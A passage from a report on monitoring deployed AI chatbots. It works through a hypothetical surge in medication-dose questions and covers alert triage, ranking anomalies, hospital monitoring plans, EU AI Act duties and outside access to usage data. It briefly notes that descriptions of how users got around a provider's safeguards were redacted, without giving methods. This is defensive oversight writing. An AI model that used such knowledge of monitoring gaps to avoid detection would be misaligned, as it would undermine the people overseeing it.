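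The alert's owner doesn't work weekends, so nothing happens until Monday, day 6. The owner then spends half a day checking the count and finds that total traffic is normal, no records are missing or duplicated, and the extra requests come from about 1,900 accounts rather than one person running a script.

Checking for changes in the labelling or the product takes another day. The owner first runs the labeller on a fixed set of messages that people have labelled. Fixed cases can't show whether the labeller is still reliable on current messages, so people also check its labels on some recent ones, as *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends for AI judges in medicine. Neither check finds a problem. The release log shows no new feature or button that would invite questions about medicines.

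Authorised staff then take a day and a half to read 200 of the new dose requests and 200 from the baseline period. People caring for elderly relatives sent 20 of the baseline requests and 110 of the new ones. Applying those shares to the daily totals shows that carers' requests have risen from about 200 a day to 2,200, which accounts for the whole increase.

Judging the harm takes the next day. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, assesses severity in hospitals by scale, persistence and clinical impact. Here the scale is 2,000 extra requests a day, the rise has lasted nearly a week, and a wrong dose could seriously hurt a frail person. But nobody yet knows how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. The owner has five possible responses.

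| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Watch | The rise is fading or looks harmless |
| Evaluate the model on the new inputs | The people or their questions are new, and nobody knows how good the answers are |
| Adjust safeguards | The answers are worse than the operator will accept |
| Restrict the use | The answers are dangerous and no safeguard is ready |
| Report to an authority | Someone has suffered serious harm, or the law requires it |

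The owner chooses to evaluate the model, which takes four days, including a weekend. Pharmacists grade the chatbot's answers to 300 questions from carers and 300 from other users. They find dangerous errors in 12 of the answers to carers (4%) and three of the answers to other users (1%), perhaps because elderly patients often take several medicines at once. Before the programme, the chatbot was giving about 26 dangerous answers a day (4% of 200 plus 1% of 1,800). Now it gives about 106. The owner could not have learned from the count alone that dangerous answers had quadrupled while requests doubled.

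Staff spend six more days building and testing a safeguard that makes the chatbot ask about other medicines and refer difficult cases to a pharmacist. They release it on Monday, day 20.

To close the alert four weeks later, the pharmacists grade a new sample to check that the safeguard works, and the owner sets a new baseline and records the cause, the decision and the result. Without such records, an operator can't calculate what share of its alerts were real.

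### How the steps use up the lead

Suppose that without a monitor, the operator would have learned of the problem from a carer's complaint on day 21. The alert on day 4 therefore came 17 days earlier.

| Step | Days taken | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the owner | 2 | 6 |
| Verify the count | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Check for labelling or product changes | 1 | 7.5 |
| Read a sample | 1.5 | 9 |
| Judge the harm | 1 | 10 |
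| Evaluate the model | 4 | 14 |
| Adjust safeguards | 6 | 20 |

The response takes 16 of the 17 days, so the safeguard is ready one day before the complaint would have arrived. The alert saved more than that one day, because the operator would also have needed time to respond to the complaint. If the complaint included the conversation, staff could have skipped the early checks, but they would still have needed ten days to evaluate the model and build the safeguard, so it would have been ready on day 31. The alert therefore brought the safeguard forward by 11 days. At 106 dangerous answers a day, that would prevent nearly 1,200 if the safeguard stopped every one.

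The gain depends heavily on how soon someone reads the alert. A checklist in *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026) includes a designated reviewer with protected time, cover on at least five days a week and a backlog of no more than two weeks. These are sensible minimum standards, but if an alert went unread for the full two weeks, the safeguard would not be in place until day 32. That is a day later than with no monitor, assuming staff handle complaints immediately. A monthly review could be slower still. *Keeping an Eye on AI* combines scheduled weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts or system updates.

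An operator can measure how long its staff take to respond by inserting simulated shifts, which also test the monitor's statistics. Agreeing on some responses in advance can save time. In the example, the chatbot gives about 1,060 dangerous answers between day 10 and day 20, while staff evaluate the model and build the safeguard. If the owner already had permission to add a temporary notice telling people to check doses with a pharmacist, the notice could appear on day 10. It would inconvenience people whose answers were correct, but staff could remove it within minutes.

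*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends writing the monitoring plan before deployment. The plan should set out the baseline, alert thresholds, responsible people, escalation routes, corrective actions, and criteria for returning to an earlier version or retiring the system. Deciding these in advance makes it harder for a company to raise a threshold because an alert is inconvenient.

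### Acting against accounts

Punishing users requires stronger evidence than issuing a notice does. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic prohibits automatic action based on Clio's clusters alone because a cluster can include people who have broken no rules. If 950 of a cluster's 1,000 accounts were running a scam, banning the whole cluster automatically would also ban 50 innocent users.

Staff checks also provide evidence that a cluster doesn't contain. Anthropic's rules prohibit sexually explicit conversations, but it generally doesn't remove an account for a single one. It removed the accounts behind the role-play campaign because staff investigated them and found that they were working together.

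This rule delays action, so a campaign can continue while staff investigate. An operator could reduce the damage with a temporary measure that places little burden on innocent users, such as an hourly cap on requests from each account in the cluster.

### Ranking instead of alerting

The worked example had one alert and one owner with time to deal with it. Joshi, Gormley and colleagues report in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* that the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which curates public health data for the United States, got tens of thousands when it tested ordinary alerts. Reviewers couldn't tell whether a set of uninteresting alerts meant a calm day or a badly chosen threshold. According to an earlier account of the project, *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025), the reviewers abandoned the alerts and went back to inspecting the data by hand,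 guided by intuition and the news.

Delphi replaced the threshold with a ranking. Its system scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, then lists the series with the highest scores first. Reviewers work down the list, record the events they find, and stop when the remaining series no longer seem worth checking. The system handles up to 5 million data points a day.

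In a three-month evaluation with three reviewers, Joshi and colleagues found that reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute with the system. The baseline was the dashboard that reviewers had used to inspect data by hand after giving up on alerts, although the paper's abstract describes the comparison as being with traditional alert-based methods. Reviewers had found one or two events per session with the dashboard, and they recorded up to 49 with the new system.

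Some of the gain came from a better interface. Reviewers were about five times as fast with the full system as with a bare prototype that already ranked the data. The full system added filters, maps and a standard way to record events. One reviewer recalled losing a lot of time to scrolling, sorting and documenting under the earlier approaches.

The events included data errors as well as possible outbreaks. In a quality check, the larger patterns reviewers recorded, such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across Puerto Rico, matched notable public health events. But the evaluation did not measure how many events the reviewers missed, whether they found outbreaks sooner or whether anyone acted on what they found. It also had no comparison group, so some of the difference could reflect how many events occurred in each period. The 54-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that ranking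 helps reviewers detect outbreaks earlier, though it is good evidence that ranking makes a huge volume of data manageable.

An operator tracking 2,000 concepts could rank them each morning and have someone read the top 20. Unlike a threshold, this would keep the workload fixed. But a real change ranked 21st would go unread, and the reviewer may stop sooner if the first few rows are dull. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and believe that unreviewed events are far more common than misjudged ones.

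When changes are ranked by how unusual they are, a surge of questions about a hit film can rank above a small rise in questions about nerve agents. The operator could multiply each score by a weight for potential harm. It could also keep ordinary alerts for a few serious concepts and rank only the rest, so that someone would always be responsible for the most dangerous changes.

### Monitoring plans in hospitals

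Some hospitals have begun to write down who must act when an AI system changes. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe a framework that Stanford Health Care uses for both traditional and generative AI. It covers three things:

- *System integrity* is whether the system is running without errors, and whether changes to the surrounding software have affected it.
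- *Performance* is whether it stays accurate as medical practice, and therefore its input data, changes.
- *Impact* is whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

For each system, a monitoring plan specifies the metrics, when to review them, who should act when they change, and what that person should do. This covers most of what someone needs to act on an alert. In this framework, input drift matters because it can reduce accuracy, so the natural response is to measure accuracy again. An operator watching for misuse needs other responses too, because a chatbot can be accurate while helping someone run a scam. Keyes and colleagues name cost as an obstacle, along with conflicting priorities and definitions of success in large organisations.

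Vanderbilt University Medical Center has designed a system to monitor AI tools across the organisation. Salwei, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system*, held nine design sessions with clinicians, leaders and technical experts, built a working version, and then interviewed eight people about it. The system has performance dashboards, expandable summaries, and a page for each model. The study is useful evidence about what staff want to see, but Salwei and colleagues did not test whether the system leads to faster or better decisions. They also found it challenging to support teams across a health system in tracking and responding to problems.

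These hospitals are probably ahead of most. In the interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most institutions and research groups used ad hoc methods. One clinical informatics chief recalled that their hospital did no monitoring about five years earlier and started by checking each model once a year. IHI reports that most organisations still rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that methods for generative AI remain unsettled.

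According to IHI, some organisations give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. For a chatbot, they might be a specialist in the type of harm, a statistician and an engineer. In the dose example, all three would have had work to do. One of them would still need the final say, because otherwise each might wait for another to act on the alert.

### What European law requires

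The current text of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to monitor them after release (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). These include systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. A general chatbot probably doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it about medicines, though one sold as a medical device could.

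Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The purpose of this monitoring is to identify any need for immediate "corrective or preventive actions" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*).

Article 72 of the EU AI Act does not mention input drift. A provider might need to monitor inputs to know whether its system is still accurate enough to comply, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes input drift in its plan for meeting Article 72. But that plan is only a proposal, and a provider that measured errors directly could reasonably argue that it had complied.

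The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which should provide more detail. The Act originally called for a binding template. In 2025, the Commission proposed dropping that requirement to allow more flexibility, according to a Council of the EU document.

The duty's start date is less clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems (Chapter III of the Act) until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains the monitoring duty in Article 72. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats the duty as having applied since 2 August 2026 to systems in certain regulated products.

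That reading follows the dates, but the duty would require little yet, because the postponed chapter contains both the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements it must meet. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems released before that chapter applies, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Article 72 therefore probably won't require much monitoring before December 2027.

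A narrower rule already applies to general chatbots. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "abuse detection mechanisms" among the possible safeguards and expect providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Providers could observe misuse by counting requests to undress people, as in the Grok case, though the law does not specifically require this.

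Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. Providers file these reports after the harm has occurred, so the reports can confirm an early warning but not replace it.

### Who outside the company could see the signals

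Article 72 does not require a provider to publish its monitoring data, but regulators can demand information in some cases. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to inspect companies' premises, copy their records, order access to their AI systems and appoint independent experts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the office's responsibilities include systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would cover the best-known chatbots.

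The AI Office can also order a company to keep data needed to check its compliance, which could preserve the old messages that staff need to tell real drift from a change of labeller. But these powers are for enforcing the Act and don't give the AI Office a daily feed of concept counts. An inspection that starts after a suspected violation is unlikely to provide early warning.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot gave a different kind of access to outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR's part is the closest to monitoring drift. Anthropic drew METR's sample of about 250,000 coding conversations from a period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare use before and after the release.

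The pilot was far too slow to give early warning. The conversations dated from April and May, the groups had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic published the data in August. In the dose example, the complaint would have arrived long before the study's results.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed every open-ended cluster before the groups could see it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. Anthropic reports that it shared most of the clusters about misuse but redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards. Redacting these is a reasonable precaution before publication, but a safety overseer would particularly want to see them. The groups were free to publish findings that reflected badly on the company.

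Faster sharing is technically possible. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a shared monitor for radiology AI at two sites in Britain's National Health Service, in a simulated clinical setting. Each site processed its own data, and the central monitor could track the AI's behaviour at both without receiving patient information. AI companies could similarly send weekly concept counts to an outside body, which might notice a scam spreading across several chatbots but too small to stand out on any one of them. The companies would first have to agree on how to define each concept, and the counts would need the same privacy protections as any other release.

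An outside body with only the counts could not have completed the early checks in the dose example, because it could not read messages or run a new labeller on old ones. It would also need a record of labeller and product changes, and the right to have the operator re-label a sample or answer questions about that sample within a fixed time. Otherwise, the operator could dismiss any worrying rise as a labelling error, and nobody outside could check that explanation.
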